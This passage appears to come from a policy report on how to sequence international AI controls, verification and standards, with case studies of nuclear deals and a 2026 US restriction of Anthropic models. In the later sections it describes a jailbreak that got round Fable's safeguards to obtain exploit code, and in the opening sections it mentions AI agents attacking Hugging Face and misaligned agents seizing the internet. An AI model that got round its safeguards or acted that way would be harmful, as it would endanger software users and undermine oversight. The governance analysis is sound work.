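| Slow outside connections that keep a group of chips from joining a large training run | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology | Needs physical access and monitoring | Scher and Thiergart |
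| Tamper-resistant devices added to existing chips | One version in under two years, on a 2024 estimate | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Scher and Thiergart; Baker and colleagues |
| Re-running part of the declared work to confirm it | Needs research | Needs a data centre that both sides trust | Scher and Thiergart |
| Security features built into chips | Some are already common, but not secure enough for this use | Owners may have to replace older chips | Baker and colleagues |

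The verification methods that are ready depend on people or on physical access to a building. Those that need research are meant to show what the chips are doing without exposing the owner's secrets, and to withstand a state determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the chip-based methods until engineers make substantial progress.

Proving that nobody has done a forbidden training run is especially hard, because inspectors must account for nearly all of a data centre's computing time. A hypothetical data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 90% of that time, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. A forbidden run that needs 2 million chip-hours would not fit into one such site's unexplained time in a month, but it would fit if split across three sites. Scher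 and Thiergart expect developers to get better at spreading training over many sites, and think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small ones.

Even so, Scher and Thiergart think that states could probably verify many agreements very soon if they had to, because giving inspectors access can often replace technology. If a state lets inspectors into its data centres, there is less need for chips that can prove their location. How soon states could verify an agreement therefore depends partly on how much intrusion governments will accept, which engineers can't estimate.

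Companies have already begun testing on-site checks. By mid-October 2026, about a month after Amodei's pledge, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had office space at Anthropic and roughly the same system access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to model architecture or customer data. Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings on risks but could require narrow redactions, which METR could dispute in public.

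OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September, but the agreements it announced with four outside groups in November gave them less. OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo Research, one of the four, can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something, according to terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI defended the agreements by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Until such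 standards exist, each company can negotiate its own terms with its evaluators.

Giving auditors access does not guarantee that they will understand what they see, either. After OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at the company. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. On-site auditing is usable now in that it can start within weeks, but auditors may still miss a great deal.

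### The cost of waiting

Amodei's own forecast makes a long wait look dangerous. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The quickest secure chip add-on would take up to two years to develop after someone funds the work. If some measure of AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years, and the finished device might check compliance with rules written for much weaker systems.

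If a government restricts nothing while standards and verification are being completed, chip sales and model releases go ahead, including those that nobody can reverse. Under the timing test, a long gap makes even a leaky control worth having, as long as it keeps doing more good than harm each month. Anthropic adds that the chance to secure a lead over China may not last, so a control delayed until verification is complete could come too late to have much effect.

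Even a ban on superintelligent AI needs a defined threshold, and no inspector can yet measure whether a model is too powerful for humans to control. Some critics still would not wait. Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI with Senator Bernie Sanders, told Amodei's readers that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

The best answer to the objection that this sequence causes delay is to start with what inspectors can already check. A government could require companies to declare their chips and admit inspectors to count them. It could also protect whistleblowers and require companies to publish their safety practices, then send evaluators to check whether the companies follow them. None of this requires new hardware. Controls based on chip location could follow soon afterwards, while controls based on model safety would wait for better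 tests.

This shortens the wait for some controls but does not solve the hardest cases, such as a secret training run spread over many small sites. It works much better at home than abroad, since counting chips in Chinese data centres requires China's consent, and Chinese employees who report a breach may need protection from their own state. Intelligence gathering needs no consent and is already available. But Baker and colleagues warn that third parties have trouble verifying what intelligence agencies find, so a government that used intelligence to catch a rival cheating might struggle to convince anyone else.

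## The case for bringing them in by linked steps

People who favour linked steps want to spare both sides from having to go first. A state that admits foreign inspectors to its data centres first may get nothing in return, and one that lifts its chip controls first may find that the inspectors never get in. Linked steps would tie each control to the standard and the checking it needs, so that each step by one side obliges the other to take one.

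Suppose each side has promised concessions worth 100 to the other. A side that delivers everything first can lose 100 if the other cheats. If they take turns delivering in ten equal parts, a side that stops as soon as the other cheats loses only 10. The numbers are invented, but states that distrust each other might prefer instalments for this reason. The drawback is that either side also has ten occasions to stop.

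AI governance designs differ on how much must be ready before the first control takes effect. One requires an agreed safety standard, another requires tested verification, and a third requires little more than inspectors and two governments willing to admit them.

### Certificates that open markets

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. To get a certificate, a state would have to write the international standards into its own law and show that it could enforce them. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states AI chips. Civil aviation already works roughly like this. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar airlines from countries that do not meet international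 safety standards.

The scheme begins with the standard. Trager and colleagues propose that governments use a global summit to plan the organisation and agree on its structure within six months. They set no deadline for the standards, which depend on international consensus about the minimum a state should require. A government that dislikes the project could therefore accept the organisation and argue about the standards for years. To avoid such delays, they would let a smaller group start without the others and expand later, which also gives reluctant states a reason to compromise.

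In a second step, after some lead time, a state would have to put the trade restrictions into its own law to keep its certificate. The restrictions would then apply to a country that broke the agreement unless someone changed the law, so a government would need political will to avoid punishing that country rather than, as is usual, to punish it. But governments would be harder to persuade to join on these terms, and Trager and colleagues concede that if one large market left, others could follow in succession.

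The organisation would decide which states pass, and each member state would enforce the result at its own border. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving some board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, does for leading nuclear states. Poorer states could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them, so they would not have to build a regulator before qualifying.

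Unlike a Chinese lab under today's chip controls, a state under this scheme knows, on paper, how to end the restriction. But Trager and colleagues expect that a certificate would be necessary but not sufficient for buying chips, since exporting governments also weigh other factors. A state could adopt the standards, pass its assessment and still get no chips. If rivals expect that, their only reason to comply is access to markets.

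### Six stages, with the limits in the fourth

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote a draft treaty at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. An appendix describes how the United States and China might get there:

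1. The two countries make a joint declaration on responsible AI and promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They begin tracking chips and researching verification.
2. They exchange confidential reports each year on their most consequential AI systems and announce major training runs in advance.
3. They negotiate the limits on training, chips and research, and test ways of checking what chips are doing.
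4. The treaty takes effect.
5. Governments work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. They put the solutions in place and build it safely.

This plan is closer to putting standards and verification first, gradually, than to the series of linked steps it resembles. The treaty's limits on training, chips and research all take effect together at the fourth stage. Before that, the two countries mostly trade information for information. Neither gets chips or relief from a control in return for opening up, and the appendix has no dates or tests for moving from one stage to the next. Scher and colleagues call the plan "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation".

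It also fits awkwardly with their case for urgency. They argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as the training of the next one, and that chips get harder to track as more of them spread around the world. Yet the third stage depends on methods of checking chip use that *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (Scher, 2025) describes as early-stage research. If the limits take effect only after those methods pass their tests, someone could train a dangerous system first.

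Once the treaty is in force, the steps follow quickly on set dates. Owners of the largest groups of chips must register them immediately, while owners of smaller groups have more time.

| Size of cluster, in H100 chips or equivalent | Registered by | Time the smallest such cluster needs to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| Over 1,000 | Day 10 | 11.7 days |
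| Over 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| Over 16 | Year 2 | 731 days |

Each deadline falls just before the smallest cluster in its row could reach the limit. Larger clusters in the same row could reach it sooner. One with 5,000 chips would need about 2.3 days, so it could finish a banned run a week before its deadline. Scher and colleagues partly address this gap by asking each government to track clusters of more than 1,000 chips on its own territory before the treaty begins. Foreign governments would have to rely on intelligence and voluntary disclosures in the meantime.

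The United States and China would decide nearly everything by consensus on an Executive Council, at least until they admitted other members. Inspectors from both countries would also have to approve each training run between the two limits. Requiring both countries to agree prevents either from loosening the treaty alone, but it also lets either block a change that the technology has made necessary. The one emergency exception would let the head of the treaty's technical body change a limit at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

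### Inspectors before better technology

In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) of the Center for AI Safety think a slowdown could begin with the United States and China sending human inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could walk around the labs and data centres, question employees, and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. Companies already keep most of these records, so they would mostly just need to give the inspectors permission to see them.

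The first control and the first checks would start together. In Choussat and Khoja's sequence, the United States slows its own companies and offers China a reciprocal audit. Inspectors then examine the jobs that use the most computing power to check compliance with limits on, for example, using AI to design its successors. Engineers develop better verification during the slowdown. The plan depends on political will in Washington and Beijing, and either government can refuse access or withdraw it later. If one does, Choussat and Khoja's fallback is for the other to slow its development by force, through export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. Such a failure would be much more dangerous than a loss of trade.

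This design best answers the complaint that verification is never ready, since inspections are among the methods that could start immediately. It is less good at addressing companies' concerns about secrecy. Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors would do companies little additional harm because spies can steal their secrets anyway. But Anthropic withheld model architecture and customer data even from METR, and it would presumably resist harder if the inspectors worked for the Chinese government. A government could overrule the company, though it might share the company's concerns if its country's labs were ahead and had more secrets to lose.

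Inspectors inside known companies also can't detect a project elsewhere. To find one, Choussat and Khoja propose comparing chipmakers' production and sales records with the chips companies declare, then studying satellite images and electricity use. Smuggling makes this harder. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by late 2025. Sales records might show that chips were missing but not where they had gone. With 10,000 H100s, a project could reach the MIRI draft's training limit in little more than a day.

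Choussat and Khoja draw a comparison with the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases. Scher points out that governments own their warheads, whereas private companies do most AI development. Counting warheads is also easier than judging research. A better test of linked steps is an agreement in which inspectors had to confirm a long list of changes before anyone got paid.

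### Iran: relief on the inspectors' report

In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. The two sides had little trust in each other, so they set out the order of steps in detail. EEAS's *Annex V*, the implementation plan published by the EU's diplomatic service, lists the triggers for the steps, and Arms Control Association's *JCPOA at a glance* gives the dates of the earlier steps.

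| Stage | Trigger | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the agreement | Both sides prepare their laws and arrangements |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | IAEA confirms that Iran has taken the agreed steps | First and largest round of sanctions relief |
| Transition Day, October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day, or sooner if the IAEA concludes that all Iran's nuclear material is in peaceful use | More relief, and permanent laws on both sides |
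| Termination Day, October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, unless UN sanctions have returned | UN restrictions end |

The preparation after Adoption Day solved much of the problem of who goes first. The EU passed a regulation ending sanctions and the United States issued waivers, both to take effect only on Implementation Day, while Iran made physical changes such as sending enriched uranium abroad. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* ended the UN sanctions when the Council received the IAEA's report, without another vote, so no member could accept Iran's concessions and then block the UN's sanctions relief. The IAEA reported that its inspectors in Iran had confirmed the required measures, and relief began the same day.

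The exchange held for a little over two years. In May 2018, President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began restoring US sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran started to exceed those limits in 2019, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

Much of this was political. Trump objected that the deal ignored Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region, and reordering the steps would not have addressed that. But he also objected that some nuclear limits would expire, which is a complaint about sequence. The sequence also made the deal easier to leave. US relief depended on waivers and orders that a later president could undo alone, because the annex did not require the administration to seek permanent legislation until Transition Day. Iran had likewise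 put off ratifying the Additional Protocol until then. An earlier deadline might have bound both sides more tightly, but Congress was so hostile to the agreement in 2015 that it would more likely have prevented any agreement.

### The snapback clause

The negotiators had planned for the possibility that Iran would break the deal. Ordinarily the Security Council must pass a resolution to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members can veto it. Resolution 2231 reversed this through a mechanism known as "snapback". If a participating state complained of significant non-performance, the Council had 30 days to pass a resolution continuing the sanctions relief, or the old sanctions would return. Because their return required no resolution, Russia and China could not veto it.

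The United States tried to trigger the clause in August 2020, but the attempt had no effect because most Council members held that a country that had left the agreement was no longer a participant and could not use the clause. Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim when they triggered it on 28 August 2025. Only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned a month after the three countries triggered the clause.

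Snapback was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025, so the Europeans had to use it before then. The agreement's final date was meant to give Iran an end to the restrictions, but it also gave Iran's opponents a deadline for restoring them.

The reversal took legal effect but did not bring back the inspections. The IAEA had already lost access to key sites after Israel and the United States attacked Iran in June 2025, and it still had none in late October 2026, according to NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access*. The one exception was the Bushehr power plant, where checks continued, as Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access* notes. Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat snapback as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal, and Resolution 2231 recorded the warning. Snapback was therefore most useful as a threat,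 since the Europeans had little left to threaten Iran with once they carried it out.

It also made the next bargain harder. Russia and China refused to recognise the restored sanctions, and by September 2026 the UN's sanctions committee was paralysed (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). The United States and Iran had signed a memorandum in June to end a new war and open 60 days of talks. But the economic relief Iran wanted depended on a divided Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). Lifting the restored sanctions takes a new resolution, and this time any permanent member can veto it.

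The memorandum seems to have been vague about inspection as well. The Express Tribune's *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that the head of the IAEA said the memorandum gave his inspectors access, in the same week that Iran's deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans. In 2015 the parties listed Iran's required steps down to the paragraph, which left less room for such disagreement.

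The Iran agreement is good evidence that hostile states can complete a linked exchange when they have a precise list of steps and an inspector that both sides accept. It is weaker evidence about how long such an exchange can last. The United States left while the inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying, so the agreement's collapse doesn't show whether Iran would have complied to the end.

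### North Korea: freeze first, full inspection later

The United States had tried a more loosely linked series of steps with North Korea two decades earlier. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its small reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the frozen sites. In return, the United States promised 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year and arranged for an international consortium to build two reactors less suited to making weapons material, with a target date of 2003.

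The freeze needed only a simple check, so it could begin within weeks. Full inspection would have covered how much plutonium North Korea had made before 1994. North Korea did not have to accept that inspection until the consortium had finished a significant portion of the reactor project, just before key nuclear parts were due to arrive.

That tied the hardest verification step to a construction schedule. The project ran years late, and the consortium did not pour concrete for the first reactor until August 2002. Two months later, US officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The inspectors at Yongbyon had been unable to look for it. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear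 weapon in 2006. Scher and colleagues observe that the sanctions that followed did not stop its programme.

For eight years North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon, and it never finished the two larger reactors, which would have produced far more. Full inspection never came, and an opponent of linked steps can point to that. But North Korea had threatened to leave the treaty in 1993, when the IAEA demanded to inspect two suspect sites. If the United States had insisted on full inspection before anything else, it might have got neither the inspection nor the freeze.

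Earlier inspection might not have caught the enrichment work either, since that work seems to have gathered pace only in the late 1990s. Continuing rights to visit other sites would have improved the odds. Politics also hurt the agreement. Republicans who disliked the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, the oil often arrived late, and the Bush administration came to office doubting that the agreement was worth keeping. Nobody can say whether a better sequence would have survived these problems. Tying inspection to construction was still a mistake that the negotiators could have avoided, for instance by setting a date after which North Korea had to admit inspectors or lose the oil.

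### Vetoes and convenient places to stop

The more links a chain has, the more likely one is to fail. If each link had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, a chain of three would hold 73% of the time, a chain of five 59% and a chain of ten 35%. A broken chain can still be worth having if the completed steps do some good, as the freeze at Yongbyon did. That is a reason to put useful steps early and avoid stages that achieve nothing until a later one is complete. The first stages of the MIRI appendix do moderately well by this test, since shared information about chips is useful even without a treaty.

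Parties sometimes delay because it benefits them. A party can cooperate until it has received what it wants most, then find reasons to stop, or it may settle into a middle stage that suits it. North Korea was receiving oil every year while full inspection was still some way off, and the United States had its freeze but had not yet supplied the reactors, so neither had a strong reason to hurry. In an AI agreement, a country might admit inspectors to its data centres, receive a large shipment of chips, and then argue indefinitely about access to its labs.

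One reply is to set a long-stop date, a fixed day on which a step takes effect even if its condition has not been met. In the Iran nuclear deal, the IAEA's conclusion could bring Transition Day forward, but the day would arrive after eight years regardless, so nobody could postpone it forever by disputing the conclusion. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a similar backstop for the EU's duties on high-risk AI. The drawback is that the step may take effect before it is safe. A long-stop date also can't make a party carry out a step when it thinks the other side has already cheated. When Transition Day came in October 2023, the EU kept the sanctions it was due to lift, because Iran had broken the limits.

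A long-stop date also favours whichever side gains from the step. The restricted state can wait for the date if the step is relief from a control, but has to act before the date if the step is inspection or a tighter limit. Negotiators who worry about stalling should therefore be more willing to put dates on inspections than on relief, and let relief depend on what the inspectors find.

The second reply is to start with small steps. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect a new international body for secure AI chips to quickly set a "better-than-nothing interim standard" using existing technology while it works on a permanent one. Choussat and Khoja apply much the same reasoning to inspectors. A modest first step is easier to accept and puts some checking in place early. But it could also become permanent, as interim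 chip controls have tended to, especially if the people who run it lose interest in replacing it.

Negotiators can remove some vetoes by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. Resolution 2231 did this for everyday business as well as for snapback. When the agreement's joint commission recommended approving a nuclear-related sale to Iran, the approval stood unless the Security Council rejected it within five working days. Under the emergency rule in the MIRI draft, by contrast, a tighter limit lapses after a month unless both countries confirm it. Scher and colleagues presumably want to stop officials from overreaching, but the rule lets either country restore the old limit by doing nothing.

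How well automatic reversal, the third reply, works depends on the reward. A government can restore sanctions in a day, though even Resolution 2231 protected contracts that companies had signed before snapback. It can't recall chips that the other side already owns, so rented computing power, which the owner can cut off, is a better reward for early steps. Market access could work in a similar way, through a certificate that a state must renew. Chips that the buyer keeps would come late in the chain, after inspectors had worked for some time without obstruction.

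## Controls imposed before standards existed

A government can cut off access to an AI model on its developer's servers as quickly as it can cut off rented computing power, because users never hold a copy. In June 2026 US officials did this to two Anthropic models, then allowed access to resume within three weeks. They had no agreed standard for when a model was too dangerous to offer. The case therefore tests whether officials without a standard can apply a control precisely and lift it on clear terms. In three comparable cases in biology, scientists or the US government paused research before anyone had settled the rules for doing it safely.

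### A voluntary process due in August

President Trump had ordered work on a standard ten days before the restriction. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which he signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to set the threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models crossed it. Within the same 60 days, the agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that took part could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and would choose those partners together with officials.

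The length of this head start had been in dispute. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May allowed 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump also stated that that part of the order did not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) noted in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that the order set no penalty for developers who did not take part. They warned, however, that these developers might find it harder to win government contracts.

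The framework was due by 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Until then, developers had no threshold to test their models against.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and that officials had not objected.

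On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, gave officials a report in which its researchers described a jailbreak of Fable (a way of prompting the model that gets round its safeguards). The two sides gave different accounts of the next day. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

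The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone that night.

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable stayed offline until 1 July, the day after Lutnick lifted the remaining controls and 19 days after the public lost access.

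The exemption went first to Mythos, which had fewer safeguards than Fable, even though the complaint had been about Fable's safeguards. The only precise instrument officials had was a list of approved users. They could use it for Mythos because they could name the organisations that would receive the model, but not for Fable, which would be available to anyone who signed up.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

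Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* adds that China might try to copy Mythos through distillation. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

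These fears had some basis in Anthropic's own claims. The company says Mythos finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards kept the public from using those abilities, so a serious failure in them would have been a good reason to act within hours. Sacks said the jailbreak was such a failure and gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

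Anthropic disputes this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says several less capable models found the same flaws Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic says every model it tested could do the same, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concludes that the jailbreak exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

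Some outsiders agreed. Anthropic shared Amazon's report with Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, and she told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Their support is useful evidence, but it isn't an independent test of the model, and nobody outside the government has seen the evaluation Kessler described.

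There is also some tension in Anthropic's position. In a post on its safeguards published after Fable returned, Anthropic lists exploit development among the tasks it expects Fable to block, but Amazon's researchers obtained exploit code in that one case. Whether this mattered depends on how much the code helped an attacker who could have got it from another model.

### An export without a shipment

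Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without public comment, and Kessler told the House committee that, unlike licence decisions, they don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. They suit a control imposed before a standard exists because the department doesn't have to publish a rule first.

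The legal basis was new in three respects, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. First, the department appeared to control the model itself, whereas earlier policy had at most treated a model's weights as controlled technology. Second, it treated remote use as an export, although its own officials had advised in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Third, Lutnick used a regulation about military intelligence users in particular countries to restrict all foreigners worldwide.

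He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

Fable's users see its answers but never its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a considerable stretch to call this access a release of technology. The Commerce Department's best reply may be that enough answers can help a rival build a similar model, a process called distillation. But export rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt the machine-readable version of a program, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it.

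Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal framework plausible on its face. An answer that helped someone build a controlled cyber tool might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking dangerous answers, but a ban on all foreign use would also require the claim that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't be trusted to block them. The legal case for the ban therefore depended on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

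No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to vacate it. Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion, reports in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that the company dropped the case after access returned. Commerce could therefore send another company the same kind of letter on the same legal theory.

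### Three missing tools

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Both sides knew of the same report, but one described a cyber weapon and the other described routine debugging. Without a shared measure, neither could show that the other was wrong, and they argued instead about who had been reasonable on the phone.

They also had no threshold for action. An official told Axios that the administration didn't consider other models a national security threat because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the government. Developers could not look up where that bar was. Anthropic says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks, and that if any successful jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, new releases by every frontier developer would essentially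 halt.

The third missing tool was a nationality check. Without one, Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered, so a rule about foreigners also cut off Americans. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. That is a good argument about weights, which people can copy, but a hosted model has a chokepoint in the developer's servers, where Anthropic could shut everyone out within hours.

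With more notice, Anthropic could perhaps have kept the models running for US organisations that vouched for their own staff, much as the exemption of 26 June later allowed. But notice would also have left a supposedly dangerous model online for longer. Officials who believe that a delay of hours matters will accept an imprecise control, which then also restricts users who are not suspected of anything.

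### How the terms for lifting it changed

On 13 June, the day after the letter, Sacks said the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. Anthropic could have met this simple condition and shown that it had.

The control ended on broader terms. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks and a promise by Anthropic to work on protocols and standards, which he did not explain, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that four days later he listed three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to cooperate with the government on protocols for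 these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company fell short or if circumstances changed.

None of the three has an end date or a test that Anthropic could pass. They may all be sensible, but they concern the company's future conduct more than the flaw Amazon found. The next company to receive such a letter would learn that fixing the stated problem may not be enough.

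Anthropic fixed the stated problem by training a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The company says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but causes more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also says that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with an order based on their failure.

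In the same announcement, Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to important new models and their safeguards, and to have its staff work alongside the testers. It also promised to share news of significant jailbreaks quickly and to set aside computing power for joint research. Most of these commitments resemble what Trump, on 2 June, had invited developers to do voluntarily.

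### A scale for jailbreaks

The episode also led Anthropic to begin drafting a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, as a first attempt at the missing measure. The scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four questions and add up the scores.

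| Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other tools or models can already do it | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| How many kinds of attack does it help with? | A single flaw | Many targets or techniques |
| How much work turns it into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| How easily can an attacker find it? | Months of specialist work | Already public |

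If a jailbreak scores zero on the first question, assessors stop scoring and rate the finding 0 overall. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which assessors may raise but not lower. They might raise it for a technique that works only once but reveals an unknown flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would rate as severe. The same jailbreak would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

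By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's finding would probably rate 0 as well, since other models could do everything in it. The government might not accept that result from a scale the company wrote, and the draft doesn't name an outside body to settle a disputed score. Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak rates lower as freely available models get better at hacking, even if the attacks it helps with do just as much damage. This is reasonable for judging what one company's model adds, but a government worried about the total number of attacks might want a fixed measure.

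The scale also leaves the second gap open. Anthropic promises to start work on a fix as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind. But developers cannot tell from a severity score when the government would order a model offline, and only the government can provide that threshold.

### GPT-5.6 and the secret framework

While Anthropic negotiated, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June, the day of the Mythos exemption, it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, as a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process. Sam Altman wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

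De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the restricted stage lasted two weeks. She could find no legal basis for it, only government pressure and the labs' likely calculation that resisting would hurt them more than complying. In July, Kessler was asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward. He said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. The letter to Anthropic had given other developers a reason to join a voluntary process that did not yet exist.

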